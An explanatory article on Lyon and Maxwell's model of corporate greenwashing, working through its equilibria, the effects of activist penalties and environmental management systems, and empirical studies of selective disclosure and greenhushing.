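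In the model, the firm at 0.97 is no more dishonest than the firm at 0.1. Both would mislead investors if they gained from it, and both face the same activist. They differ in what investors assume about them when they stay silent. The firm at 0.97 also rarely stays silent because of a mixed record, since it has one only about 1.5% of the time.

### When the firm has to be unpredictable

In two of the five groups, no single policy is stable. For example, a firm at r = 0.25 may have one success and one failure. If investors expect it to report both outcomes but see only a success, they give the unmentioned activity a 0.25 chance of having succeeded. That is more than the penalty of 0.2, so the firm leaves out its failure. If investors expect it to leave out failures, they lower that chance to about 0.14, which is less than the penalty, so the firm reports both.

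The solution is a mixed strategy, in which the firm greenwashes some of the time and reports everything the rest of the time, in proportions that investors anticipate correctly. ("Mixed" here is unrelated to the mixed record.) Managers need not choose at random, since the solution can equally describe many firms with the same r and θ, some of which greenwash while others report everything.

The proportions have to make the firm indifferent, because otherwise it would always choose the better report. Let p be the share of cases in which a firm with a mixed record publishes only its success. When investors see a single success, they work out the chance that the other activity succeeded too, which is

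r(1 − θ) / [(1 − θ) + (1 − r)θp].

The more greenwashing they expect, the lower this chance. For the firm to be indifferent between reporting both outcomes and hiding the failure, the chance must equal η. Solving for p gives the formula in the article:

p = (r/η − 1)(1 − θ) / [(1 − r)θ].

At r = 0.25 this is one-third. It is zero at r = 0.20, where full disclosure begins to break down, rises to 0.71 at r = 0.3 and reaches one at r = 0.33. A firm in this group gains nothing on average from greenwashing, since the improvement in its valuation equals the expected penalty. Investors still respond to a lone success, but they discount it just enough to keep more firms from hiding their failures.

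The other unstable group lies between r values of about 0.89 and 0.95, where the firm's choice between publishing its success and saying nothing depends on what investors expect. At r = 0.92, if investors expect a firm with a mixed record to greenwash, silence is worth 1.70 and greenwashing 1.65 after the penalty, so the firm prefers silence. If they expect it to be silent, the value of silence falls to 1.62 because more of the silent firms have a failure to hide. Greenwashing is then worth 1.72 because a lone success is more believable, so the firm prefers to greenwash.

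Lyon and Maxwell prove that a stable mixture exists here too, but it has no simple formula. Solving their equation numerically for this example shows that the firm stays silent in about 11% of cases at r = 0.90, 35% at 0.92 and 70% at 0.94.

A firm does not divide its reports between full disclosure and silence, because it would have to be indifferent between them. Full disclosure is always worth 1, while silence is worth 1 only if r happens to equal 1/(2 − θ). But the value of greenwashing depends on how often investors expect it, so over a range of r, the frequency of greenwashing can adjust until the firm is indifferent.

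### The four cases of Proposition 1

The proposition sets out the firm's behaviour for every r and θ, and its form depends on how large η is.

With no penalty, the condition for greenwashing is that q lies between zero and one, which is always true. Every firm with a mixed record therefore publishes its success and hides its failure, as in Shin's model.

If η is above zero but below one half, firms fall into the same five groups as in the example, in the same order, whatever the value of θ. The boundaries between the groups depend on how well informed firms are. When θ is close to zero, investors hear so little that q is almost the same as r, and both unstable groups nearly disappear. At η = 0.2, firms with r below 0.2 then report both outcomes, firms with r above 0.8 report nothing, and those in between publish only their successes. When θ is 0.9, investors are much more suspicious of a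 missing result, so a firm greenwashes every time only if its r is at least 0.71. A firm at r = 0.5 would always greenwash if θ were 0.5, but when θ is 0.9 it does so in only a third of cases.

The range in which firms always greenwash narrows as η approaches one half and disappears at one half. (The formal proposition omits the case where η is exactly one half, but the discussion that follows includes it.) Above one half, some greenwashing remains, but no firm does it every time.

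For η between one half and one, whether the firm ever greenwashes depends on how well informed it is. Lyon and Maxwell define a critical level of knowledge, θ* = 2 − 1/η, at which the boundaries r = η and r = 1/(2 − θ) cross. At η = 0.6, θ* is one-third, so firms that learn less than a third of their outcomes in time no longer greenwash. They report both outcomes if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if it is above. Better-informed firms still greenwash for some values of r.

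Greenwashing lasts longest among the best-informed firms because silence protects them less. Take two firms at r = 0.65, one that learns a fifth of its outcomes in time and one that learns half. Investors readily believe that the poorly informed firm has no news, so it would be worth about 1.19 if it stayed silent, more than the 1.05 it could get by publishing its success, hiding its failure and risking the penalty. The better-informed firm would be worth less than 1 if it stayed silent, so it would rather report both outcomes. But if investors counted on that, it would gain 0.65 by hiding the failure, for a penalty of 0.6. It therefore has to greenwash some of the time.

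When θ = 0.5 and η = 0.6, greenwashing is most frequent at r = 0.67, where a firm with a mixed record greenwashes about one time in three. The rest of the time, the firm reports both outcomes if r is just below 0.67 and says nothing if r is just above it.

Once η reaches one, the expected penalty is at least u − d. A firm can't gain more than u − d by hiding a failure, even if investors are certain that the undisclosed activity succeeded, so no firm greenwashes. The table shows all four cases for firms that learn half their outcomes in time. Each cell gives the range of r in which a firm with a mixed record behaves that way.

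| Expected penalty (η) | Reports both | Both, or only the success | Only the success | Only the success, or nothing | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | every r | never | never |
| 0.2 | below 0.20 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.33–0.89 | 0.89–0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.6 | below 0.60 | 0.60–0.67 | never | 0.67–0.74 | above 0.74 |
| 1 or more | below 0.67 | never | never | never | above 0.67 |

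The single boundary in the bottom row is r = 1/(2 − θ). Lyon and Maxwell call firms below it "informed browns" and firms above it "uninformed greens". These names can be misleading because the boundary depends on both r and θ. A firm whose activities succeed 60% of the time is an informed brown if it learns half its results before reporting, but an uninformed green if it learns only a fifth of them. A firm that expects to fail more often than it succeeds is always an informed brown, even if it knows almost nothing about its own results.

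## Which firms open up and which go silent as the threat grows

Lyon and Maxwell show in Proposition 2 that firms greenwash less as the expected penalty rises. Informed browns become more likely to disclose everything, and uninformed greens become more likely to say nothing. These changes are "weak" in the mathematical sense, which means that a firm may not respond to a small increase but never moves in the opposite direction.

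The boundary between the two groups, r = 1/(2 − θ), does not depend on the penalty. It separates firms that would disclose fully if they could not greenwash from firms that would stay silent, and a heavier penalty pushes each firm towards the choice it would make if it could not greenwash.

### Two firms under a growing threat

Suppose a success is worth 100 and a failure is worth nothing. Two firms each learn half their outcomes in time. Firm A's activities succeed 40% of the time and firm B's 90%. With θ at 0.5, the dividing line is a success rate of 67%, so A is an informed brown and B is an uninformed green. Suppose each firm now has one success and one failure.

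Without an activist, A would be worth 100 if it reported both results and 50 if it reported neither. If it reported only the success, investors would give the other activity a one-in-four chance of having succeeded and value A at 125. B would be worth 100 if it reported both results, 164 if it reported neither, and 182 if it reported only the success. Both firms therefore greenwash by reporting only the success. A's next-best choice is to report both results, which would cost it 25, while B's is to report neither, which would cost it only 18.

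When the expected penalty, αP, is 20, greenwashing still leaves A with 105, so A keeps greenwashing. It would leave B with 162, slightly less than the 164 B could get by staying silent. Neither policy is stable for B, so it goes silent in about 11% of cases and greenwashes in the rest.

At an expected penalty of 60, neither firm greenwashes. If investors trust A to report everything, A could raise its valuation from 100 to 140 by hiding the failure, but the penalty would leave it with 80. B is worth about 155 if it stays silent, 130 if it publishes only its success and risks the penalty, and 100 if it reports its failure too.

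| Expected penalty | A with a mixed record reports | B with a mixed record reports | A's expected disclosures | B's expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the success | only the success | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 20 | only the success | only the success (89%) or nothing (11%) | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| 30 | only the success (56%) or both (44%) | only the success (28%) or nothing (72%) | 0.453 | 0.868 |
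| 60 | both | nothing | 0.52 | 0.855 |

The last two columns give the average number of outcomes a firm publishes across all six possible states. These averages change little because mixed records are uncommon. When they report, 12% of firms like A and 4.5% of firms like B have one. So when the expected penalty rises from 0 to 60, a hundred firms like A publish 12 more outcomes, all failures, and a hundred firms like B publish 4.5 fewer, all successes.

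B starts to go silent once the expected penalty passes about 18, while A keeps greenwashing every time until the penalty reaches 25. In an industry with equal numbers of each, a penalty of 20 would slightly reduce total disclosure and a penalty of 60 would increase it. With other values of r, A could react first, but the example shows why a strong campaign shouldn't be judged by the results of a weak one.

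Counting disclosures also misses a benefit to honest firms. When A-type firms greenwash, investors value all those that report a single success at 125, including the ones that have disclosed everything they know and are worth 140 on average. Once the greenwashing stops, investors value these honest firms at 140. B-type firms that honestly report one success also gain, from 182 to 190. The losers are the B-type firms that have nothing to disclose. They are worth 180 on average, but investors now value them at 155 instead of 164, because firms hiding a failure now stay silent too.

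Real penalties may be closer to the light end of the table. Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of NGO Activism*, collected 1,211 public allegations by campaign groups that listed companies had made false or misleading environmental or social claims. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.34% relative to the market over the three days around an allegation. Even if campaigners caught every offender, a loss of that size would be as heavy as the penalty of 60 only for a firm whose value rises by less than about 0.6% when an activity succeeds rather than fails. The fall was about 0.6 percentage points larger for allegations about environmental issues that were financially important in the company's industry, so some firms face a much heavier threat than average.

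### Why greener firms need not disclose more

A firm with better prospects has more good news, so it might seem bound to publish more. It does if the other firm in the comparison would treat a mixed record in the same way. Proposition 4 establishes this from the expected number of disclosures under each policy:

| What the firm does with a mixed record | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|
| Reports both | 2rθ(1 + θ − rθ) |
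| Reports only the success | 2rθ |
| Reports nothing | 2rθ(1 − θ + rθ) |

All three expressions rise with r, but a greener firm may follow a different policy. By Corollary 3, if two firms are equally well informed and both have a mixed record, the firm with the lower r publishes at least as much as the other. For example, when A and B are in this position and the penalty is 60, A publishes two outcomes and B publishes none.

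The two effects work in opposite directions, and which is stronger depends on the firms. B still publishes more than A overall, 0.855 outcomes against 0.52, because it has successes to report more often. But when two firms have closer values of r, the cleaner one can publish less. With θ at 0.5 and the penalty at 60, a firm with r = 0.60 reports both results of a mixed record and publishes 0.72 outcomes on average, while a firm with r = 0.75 says nothing about a mixed record and publishes 0.66. A firm that stays silent about mixed records needs an r of 0.80 to publish as much as the r = 0.60 firm.

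Most of the reversal happens at the dividing line, r = 0.67, where firms that do not greenwash a mixed record switch from reporting both outcomes to reporting nothing, and expected disclosures drop from 0.74 to 0.59. When the penalty is only 20, expected disclosures do not drop at the line because all firms near it greenwash. At that penalty, a greener firm always publishes more in total than an equally informed dirtier one.

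The printed proof of Proposition 4 gives a different reason for the reversal, that disclosures can fall as r rises even among firms that alternate between greenwashing and full disclosure. But the algebra drops the term 4r(1 − r)θ² from one line to the next. With that term restored, expected disclosures in this group always rise with r, so the proposition holds only because greener firms go silent.

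Lyon and Maxwell contrast the result with Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model, in which a more suspicious public always leads firms to disclose more. They also think the result may explain why accounting researchers found that dirtier firms disclosed more in some data and less in others. A study that compared disclosure with performance alone would mix firms under heavy pressure with firms under none. They advise researchers to measure the pressure too, and to let its effect vary with the firm's performance.

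### Better internal measurement

In the model, an environmental management system, such as one certified to ISO 14001, raises θ. By Proposition 5, firms with mixed records get closer to full disclosure as θ approaches one.

As θ rises towards one, the dividing line 1/(2 − θ) also rises towards one, so every firm eventually becomes an informed brown and must choose between full disclosure and greenwashing. A firm with r above η still greenwashes in a share p of cases, but p is proportional to (1 − θ)/θ, so it falls to zero as θ approaches one.

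Suppose firm B installs a system that raises its θ from 0.5 to 0.95, while the expected penalty stays at 60. The dividing line is now about 0.952, just above B's r of 0.9. If B has a mixed record and stays silent, investors value it at about 62, down from 155. B now reports both outcomes about 74% of the time and greenwashes the other 26%.

Proposition 5 describes only the limit, and B's route to it is not a steady improvement:

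| B's chance of knowing an outcome (θ) | Reports both | Reports only the success | Reports nothing | Firms in 1,000 that greenwash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 46% | 54% | 53 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 26% | 0% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 9 |

At θ = 0.5, B does well enough by staying silent that it doesn't greenwash. From about 0.69 upwards, staying silent is worth so much less that B starts publishing lone successes and risking the penalty. B starts to report failures only when θ passes 0.89. A moderately good system would therefore make a firm like B greenwash more, and even at 0.95 it greenwashes more than it did when it was poorly informed. The last column also reflects that a well-informed firm more often has a mixed record.

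The effect is simpler for a firm like A. At a penalty of 20, A greenwashes every mixed record when θ = 0.5, but only about 9% of the time when θ = 0.95, even though the activist is no more threatening. Lyon and Maxwell stress this case in their abstract, claiming only that these systems discourage greenwashing by firms with poor prospects.

Better measurement alone does not make firms disclose their failures. Without an activist to penalize it, a firm with a mixed record hides its failure at every θ below one, although a well-informed firm gains little by hiding it. A firm with two failures discloses nothing, however good its measurement system.

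Firms in the model have no reason to pay for such a system. Before any results are known, investors value a firm at 2[ru + (1 − r)d], which does not depend on θ, so A is worth 80 and B is worth 180 with or without the system. Afterwards, a manager who has learned of a failure would rather not have the system. With a mixed record, B is worth 155 if it can plausibly claim ignorance and 100 if it can't.

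The system makes no difference to a manager who knows of two successes, since he can prove them anyway. Lyon and Maxwell say this of any manager with no failures, but the system hurts a manager who knows of one success and has no news of the other too, because investors now suspect him of hiding something and value B at 160 instead of 190. B can also prove two successes far more often, in 73% of cases instead of 20%, and this balances the losses.

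The formula for the initial price also leaves out the expected cost of campaigns. Including it would give some firms a small stake in whether to adopt a better system. At a penalty of 20, the better system saves A about 1.6 on average because A greenwashes less. At a penalty of 60, it costs B about 2.6 because B, which used to be safely silent, now takes risks. So A, the firm that most needs a system, has some reason to adopt one, but the saving is only 2% of its value.

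Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study by Delmas as evidence that firms see better measurement as a liability. It found that many American companies chose not to adopt ISO 14001 because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. At about the same time, Coglianese and Nash described an "explosion" of government programmes that rewarded firms for adopting management systems. They pointed out that all of these programmes were based on the unproven assumption that the systems improved environmental performance. The model doesn't need that assumption, but a management system would have the effect it predicts only if investors knew the firm had one.

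### Objections to the assumptions

The activist in the model follows a fixed rule and never considers whether an audit is worthwhile. This matters at a penalty of 60, where A discloses every failure it knows of, so an activist who investigates its lone successes will find nothing. An activist with a budget would eventually stop looking, and A would go back to greenwashing. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledged that others had given activists goals, such as maximizing environmental benefits, and listed membership, donations and change in the industry as goals that future models might use. But they cited David Baron's argument that some activists are "intransigent" and do not behave as rational actors. A fixed rule may describe those activists better.

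Real activists choose their targets. Brendel and colleagues found that campaign groups were more likely to accuse companies that were large, highly valued, often in the news and close to consumers, as well as oil and gas companies and other heavy emitters. They suggest that this is because the groups want attention for their campaigns and such companies have stronger incentives to mislead. The model can allow for this targeting because it is solved for one firm at a time, so a famous firm can have a higher α than an obscure one.

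It would be a more serious problem for the 2011 model if a firm attracted scrutiny simply by publicizing its successes. Lyon and Montgomery (2013) argue in *Tweetjacked* that environmental communication can backfire when citizens and activists feel that a company is promoting itself too much, and they expect social media to reduce greenwashing. If self-promotion itself draws criticism, a firm with two successes may keep quiet about them, whereas in the 2011 model it always reports both.

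The model also rules out false accusations, since the activist punishes only with proof. Relaxing this assumption has much larger effects than anything in Proposition 2. Suppose the activist cannot tell whether a firm knew of a failure and imposes an average penalty of 60 on every firm that publishes a lone success. An honest B with one success would then be better off silent. About 45% of B-type firms are in that position, ten times as many as have mixed records, so B's expected disclosures would fall from 0.855 to about 0.41. An honest A would still publish, because its payoff from silence is so low.

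Brendel and colleagues found some evidence that wrongful accusations are rare. They searched by hand for cases in which someone had sued a campaign group over its allegation or shown the allegation to be wrong, and found one. Resolute Forest Products sued Greenpeace for defamation and racketeering over its criticism of the company's forestry, and a court dismissed most of the claims in 2019. But companies may have other reasons not to sue, such as the publicity, and Brendel and colleagues did not try to verify the allegations themselves. Most allegations rested on the groups' own inquiries, such as laboratory tests, which cannot show what the manufacturer knew.

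Lyon and Maxwell defend the assumption that silence goes unpunished by saying that a silent firm has not greenwashed by their definition, but the definition doesn't show how activists treat quiet companies. Brendel's data don't show this either, because the researchers collected only allegations about claims that companies had made. In the example, B stays quiet because of this assumption. For B to report every mixed record in full, the average penalty would have to be about 64 for staying silent about one and about 90 for greenwashing. Later theorists built models in which firms are fined for silence.

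The assumption that firms never lie fits the evidence worst. Lyon and Maxwell defended it by arguing that activists typically complain about true information taken out of context. But Brendel and colleagues found that the most frequent charges were misleading or false statements and broken promises, such as financing a coal-fired power plant after a net-zero pledge. More than half of the alleged misconduct was in advertisements, labels, packaging and other material aimed at consumers. A model in which every statement is a fact that readers can check cannot account for broken promises. A lie is probably also easier to expose than a half-truth, because the activist has to show only that the statement is false, not what the firm knew. If so, more scrutiny might first lead some firms to switch from lying to greenwashing with half-truths.

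Performance is also fixed, so r is the same whatever the activist does. Lyon and Maxwell left the choice of environmental projects to future research. They suggested that a firm that earns credit for publishing successes may put its money into projects that are almost certain to succeed but do little good, and neglect riskier ones that would do more.

Some evidence suggests that campaigns can also improve performance. Brendel and colleagues found that after campaign groups accused companies of misleading the public about their climate impact, the companies' direct emissions, scaled by business size, fell by 8% to 9% relative to similar companies that had not faced such allegations. The reductions were concentrated in companies with many shareholders from countries that have sustainable-investing codes, so pressure from investors may explain part of the effect. In the model, the public only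 loses when a firm like B goes silent. But if a company stopped advertising its successes and also cut its emissions, a count of disclosures would miss the second part of its response to the campaign.

Finally, the model contains only one firm, and Lyon and Maxwell's only defence of this is simplicity. In an industry, an activist who spends a month investigating A has a month less for B, so a higher α for one firm may mean a lower α for another. Brendel and colleagues collected 1,211 allegations about only 286 companies, or about four each, which suggests that attention is concentrated. Rivals also affect how investors interpret silence. If B's competitors all publish their failures, investors may conclude that B could have done so too, and B's 155 for saying nothing would shrink even if the penalty stayed the same.

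## Tests on company data (2009 to 2026)

A direct test of the model would need companies whose risk of punishment for half-truths suddenly rose, while their knowledge of their own results and the public's expectations of them stayed the same. Researchers could then count how many began to publish their failures and how many stopped publishing anything. None of the studies below isolates such a change. Most compare companies that already face different amounts of scrutiny, usually because they are based in different places. One widely used measure also gives a company that discloses nothing the same score as one that discloses everything.

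### The evidence available in 2011

Lyon and Maxwell's article cites two earlier studies of outside pressure. In 1992, Patten compared what oil companies published before and after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska. On average, the companies doubled their environmental reporting.

The spill is the closest any of these studies comes to an outside shock, since the rest of the industry had no part in it. Oil companies are plausible informed browns, so the model would expect them to disclose more when campaigners became more threatening. But the spill probably also made the public more pessimistic about oil companies. In the model that lowers r, which can push a company towards full disclosure even if campaigners are no more dangerous. The length of a company's environmental reporting is also a poor measure of its candour, because a company can write more just by describing more of its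 successes.

The other study, by Reid and Toffel in 2009, examined shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. Companies were more likely to answer a request for information about their carbon emissions if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or against others in their industry. Investors who file a resolution asking for disclosure penalise silence, whereas the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model leaves silent companies alone. It is not surprising that companies disclose more when refusing would lead to a public dispute.

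### Utilities that reported cuts while their emissions rose

In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. The department advertised publicity and better relations with regulators as the main benefits of joining, and consultants advised that joining might delay regulation. The rules were deliberately loose. A utility could report on the whole company or a single project, decide where the project began and ended, and measure its reductions against past emissions or a hypothetical level. A company that made one power station more efficient and ran another one harder could report only the first change without writing anything false.

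*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) summarises the pair's 2011 comparison of electric utilities that joined the registry with those that did not. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the non-participants' emissions fell. Utilities were less likely to join in states where a larger share of the population belonged to the Sierra Club, one of the biggest American environmental organisations.

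The Sierra Club result appears to match the model's prediction about silence, since cleaner companies in places with more activists published nothing, although they had good news. But the non-participants were also more likely to be shrinking, so some of their emissions probably fell because they were selling less electricity, and a shrinking company has less need to impress regulators. It is also hard to treat utilities as uninformed greens, because every large utility had to file its fuel use with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and anyone could work out its emissions from that. Nobody could have believed that a utility didn't know its own figures, and the model treats such a company as an informed brown, which should respond to pressure by disclosing everything.

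The utilities are unusually good subjects because their fuel filings, which a company officer had to certify and an independent accountant had to check, show what really happened. In the 2014 study, Kim and Lyon used the filings to check the claims of 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003. Their measure is the reported reduction minus the actual reduction, divided by the reported reduction. A utility that reported a cut of 100 tons scores 0.2 if it really cut 80, −0.3 if it cut 130, and 1.5 if its emissions rose by 50.

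Scores clustered around zero, with a median of 5.5%, so the typical participant was fairly accurate. Many overstated their cuts, but many others understated them, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwashing".

Growing utilities tended to overstate. Kim and Lyon argue that this is because a growing company needs permits for new plant, and regulators treat companies more kindly if they have volunteered for environmental programmes. The effect was weaker in states with more Sierra Club members. An extra one per cent of growth went with 63.2% more overstatement in a state with no members (an extrapolation), but only 22.6% more in a state with the average number, 1.7 per thousand people. The effect was also weaker in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws, and in states that took more enforcement actions against polluters.

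Understatement was more common in states that had deregulated their electricity markets. Deregulation ended regulators' guarantee of a fair return on utilities' investments, so managers had to worry more about shareholders, who may see an emissions cut as money wasted. Kim and Lyon cite studies in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary cuts. Among utilities in deregulated states, those with lower profits understated more. Sierra Club membership also reduced this effect, though by less. A billion-dollar fall in net income was associated with 188% more understatement in a state with no members and 133% more in a state with average membership.

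Lyon and Maxwell's model cannot account for this behaviour, because investors in it always value a success more than a failure. If some investors prefer the failure because it cost less, a company has a reason unrelated to activists to hide good news.

Together with the 2011 result, the overstatement figures fit the model reasonably well. Where environmental groups were stronger, fewer utilities joined the registry, and growth produced less exaggeration among those that did. But the first finding may partly explain the second. If the companies most inclined to exaggerate stayed out of the registry in states with many Sierra Club members, those that joined would look more honest even if no company had changed what it wrote.

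### Weighing disclosures by the damage behind them

Few industries have to file certified records from which outsiders can calculate their emissions. For their draft *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel compared companies across industries and countries using data they bought from Trucost, a British firm that estimates companies' environmental impact. The version they later published with Yanhua Zhou covers 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

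For each company, Trucost lists the environmental indicators relevant to its industries, such as emissions of particular pollutants, and records which of them the company publishes worldwide figures for. It also puts a dollar value on the environmental damage that each indicator measures. Marquis and Toffel take the share of indicators that a company publishes and subtract the share of its total damage that those indicators account for. A high score means that the company publishes many figures but leaves out the ones that account for most of its damage.

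Suppose a company has five relevant pollutants, which cause damage of $50 million, $30 million, $10 million, $6 million and $4 million.

| What the company publishes | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The three least harmful | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| The two most harmful | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants. It looks very open because it publishes 81% of its indicators, but those 22 pollutants account for only 51% of the damage, so it scores 0.30, the difference between the two percentages.

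In the bottom row of the table, full disclosure and silence both score zero. This makes Lyon and Maxwell's model hard to test, because it predicts full disclosure from some companies and silence from others. If a campaign made half of a group of greenwashing companies publish everything and the other half publish nothing, the average score would fall to zero and the campaign would look like a complete success. Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results. Silent companies therefore probably don't explain the findings, but the repeated analysis doesn't show how many companies went silent because of scrutiny.

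The third row is also odd. A company that goes from publishing everything to publishing only its two worst figures drops from 0 to −0.4, so it scores as less selective even though it now tells the public less.

The measure also does not show whether a company that omits its ammonia emissions is hiding them or has never measured them. The published indicators are less harmful than the omitted ones, but they are not necessarily good news. A company that discloses a small harm and omits a large one may have no successes to report.

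Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) report in *Environmental disclosure*, a summary for general readers, that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective than others in what they disclosed. More damaging companies have more to hide, so they might publish only their flattering figures. But campaigners and the press also watch them more closely, so they may fear getting caught, and the paper reports that this second effect was stronger.

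Environmentally damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively in countries with many environmental groups, or with strong civil liberties and political rights. The same was true in countries with closer ties to the rest of the world, and among damaging companies listed on a foreign stock exchange. Marquis and colleagues attribute these last two results more to norms than to fear, since managers who deal with foreign investors get used to stricter standards of openness.

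These findings agree with the half of the model that concerns informed browns. The finding about damaging companies is weak evidence on its own, because the model can produce it without any activist. A company whose activities nearly always fail rarely has a mixed record. If every outcome were known, 18% of companies would have one at a success rate of 10%, compared with 50% at a success rate of 50%. The interaction with environmental groups is stronger evidence. If damaging companies were less selective only because they had little good news to select from, the number of campaigners living nearby should make no difference.

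Even so, the study compares different countries rather than the same country before and after its campaigners became stronger. It measures the strength of environmental groups by each country's number of member organisations in the International Union for Conservation of Nature in 2003, divided by its population in 2004, and this figure stays fixed for the whole period. Countries with many such groups may also have stricter disclosure laws, better newspapers or managers who were more open to begin with. Marquis and Toffel control for each country's membership of international environmental bodies and for company size, profitability, industry and reputation, but these controls can't rule out every such difference.

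The meaning of "damaging" is also in some doubt. According to the draft, Trucost estimates a company's pollution from its revenue in each of 464 industries and the typical pollution per dollar in those industries. Two steelmakers with equal sales would get the same figure even if one ran much cleaner furnaces. This would be a serious flaw in a study of environmental performance, but it may matter less here because r in the model is what outsiders expect of a company, and they judge a steelmaker largely by the fact that it makes steel.

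*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, used data on 4,484 companies in 38 countries to separate general visibility from the characteristics that expose a company to criticism in a particular field. Companies that were only well known disclosed less selectively only where civil society was able to scrutinise them. A famous company in a country without free campaigners gets attention but is not audited, so the finding qualifies any theory in which prominence alone keeps companies honest.

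In *Does religiosity influence corporate greenwashing behavior?*, Gomes, Marsat and colleagues (2024) applied the Trucost measure to 601 American companies from 2005 to 2019. Companies based in counties with more religious adherents were less likely to disclose selectively, and those that did were less selective. Gomes and colleagues considered two explanations, that religious communities disapprove of manipulation and that they avoid risk, and their tests favoured the second. If that is right, managers see selective disclosure as risky, as Lyon and Maxwell assume. But a cautious manager can avoid the risk by publishing either the damaging figures or no figures at all, and the score again does not distinguish between the two.

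### Greenhushing

The model's more surprising prediction is that some companies respond to pressure by withholding good news. Keeping quiet about real progress on sustainability, for any reason, is called greenhushing. It is hard to study because researchers have to find out about progress that the company has chosen not to mention.

There is anecdotal evidence of greenhushing. According to a World Economic Forum report cited in *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies did not disclose the climate targets they had set. The paper then attempts a large statistical test, using 1,512 companies from a global share index between 2003 and 2022.

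Its theory differs from Lyon and Maxwell's in assuming that publicity itself attracts scrutiny, as Lyon and Montgomery suspected, and that scrutiny is fallible, so a well-run company may fail an inspection. Investors can't see whether a company is well run, but they think it more likely if the company has many sustainability initiatives. A badly run company copies the publicity of a well-run one to avoid revealing that it is badly run.

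Suppose scrutiny clears a well-run company 80% of the time and a badly run one 40% of the time. Under the study's formula, companies with middling reputations should then publicise themselves most. On a scale from zero to one, the best publicity level is about 0.05 for a company that investors give a 10% chance of being well run, about 0.09 at 30%, 0.05 again at 70%, and below 0.01 at 90%. Publicity does little for a company that investors distrust, because even a good result barely changes their minds. It also does little for a company they already trust, which has more to lose if an inspection goes badly.

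To test this, the researchers score each company on 21 yes-or-no questions about internal action, such as whether it has a social responsibility committee or uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. Another 24 questions cover external action, such as whether the company reports on its efforts to cut greenhouse gases or has publicly endorsed the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business. If greenhushing is common among the most active companies, external action should rise with internal action up to a point and then fall.

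Whether external action falls at high levels of internal action depends on the method of comparison. When the researchers grouped companies into ten bands by internal action, external action rose all the way to the top band, though more slowly towards the end. It peaked in the sixth band only when they also accounted for each company's external action the year before. They also fitted a curve to the data, which peaked at an internal score of about 0.80 in the basic version, 0.72 when they compared each company with itself over time, and 0.45 when they also accounted for the previous year's external action. The average company scored 0.41.

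In the simplest comparison, companies that do more also say more, as ordinary disclosure theory would predict. The version that allows for last year's publicity is closer to a test of whether active companies add to their publicity. They do not, but this may be because they have little left to add. A company that already gets a "yes" on 22 of the 24 questions can add only two more. The most active companies are probably nearer that ceiling than others, so they could show the same pattern without hiding anything.

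If the database behind the internal score relies mainly on public documents, as such ratings usually do, it can't record an initiative that a company has never disclosed. The study would then detect companies that disclose an initiative in some places but not in others, and would miss those that don't disclose it anywhere.

The researchers measure reputational threat by how few public controversies a company has had, reasoning that a company with a clean record faces higher expectations and has more reputation to lose. Companies with no controversies had external scores about 0.026 lower than companies involved in all 23 kinds that the database tracks. Their external scores also peaked at a lower level of internal action. But the difference in external scores was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which comes closest to testing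 the effect of a change in threat. The researchers suggest that controversy scores vary too little from year to year to reveal an effect. They may well be right, since the median company had no controversies.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a clean record is closer to r than to α or P. It shows that outsiders expect good things of a company, and the model predicts that such companies stay silent more often. It doesn't show that anyone has become more likely to investigate them. The result could even be read the opposite way, since the companies with many controversies are the ones critics have actually attacked, and they publicise their efforts slightly more.

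### Activists, lawsuits and political backlash

Companies that go quiet may fear different people, but the model covers only activists who punish half-truths. A lawsuit over misleading claims works much like an activist's campaign but can be harsher. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which makes it easier to prove what the company knew, and damages may hurt the company more than bad publicity. In the model's terms, both α and P rise. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites legal challenges to HSBC and Coca-Cola over their environmental claims as one reason companies with good records keep quiet. Lawyers may also tell a company to drop vague promises and advertising slogans, which the model leaves out.

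Political backlash is different because the critics object to the success itself. A politician who thinks companies shouldn't spend money on climate policy may attack a company for an accurate report. Such critics don't need an audit because they aren't looking for a hidden failure.

In the example, firm B's activities succeed 90% of the time. At an expected penalty of 60 for greenwashing, B is worth 200 if it reports two successes and about 155 if it says nothing. An activist who punishes only half-truths never deters B from reporting two successes. But if politicians impose a cost of 50 on any company that publicises a success, B stays quiet, because it would gain only about 45 by reporting. Once companies with good news join the silent ones, investors value silent companies more highly. If every B-type company is silent, investors value each of them at the average, 180, and a backlash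 that costs more than 20 is enough to keep them all quiet.

The three fears should therefore affect disclosure differently. If companies fear activists, those with mixed records should go quiet, while those with uniformly good records should keep disclosing as before. If they fear litigation, they should first remove the claims that would be hardest to defend in court, and might keep publishing audited figures. If they fear political hostility, they should withhold even complete and verified good news, mainly where the hostile politicians have power over them. Kim and Lyon's deregulated utilities are closest to the political case because their audience disliked green spending, but that audience was shareholders, not politicians.

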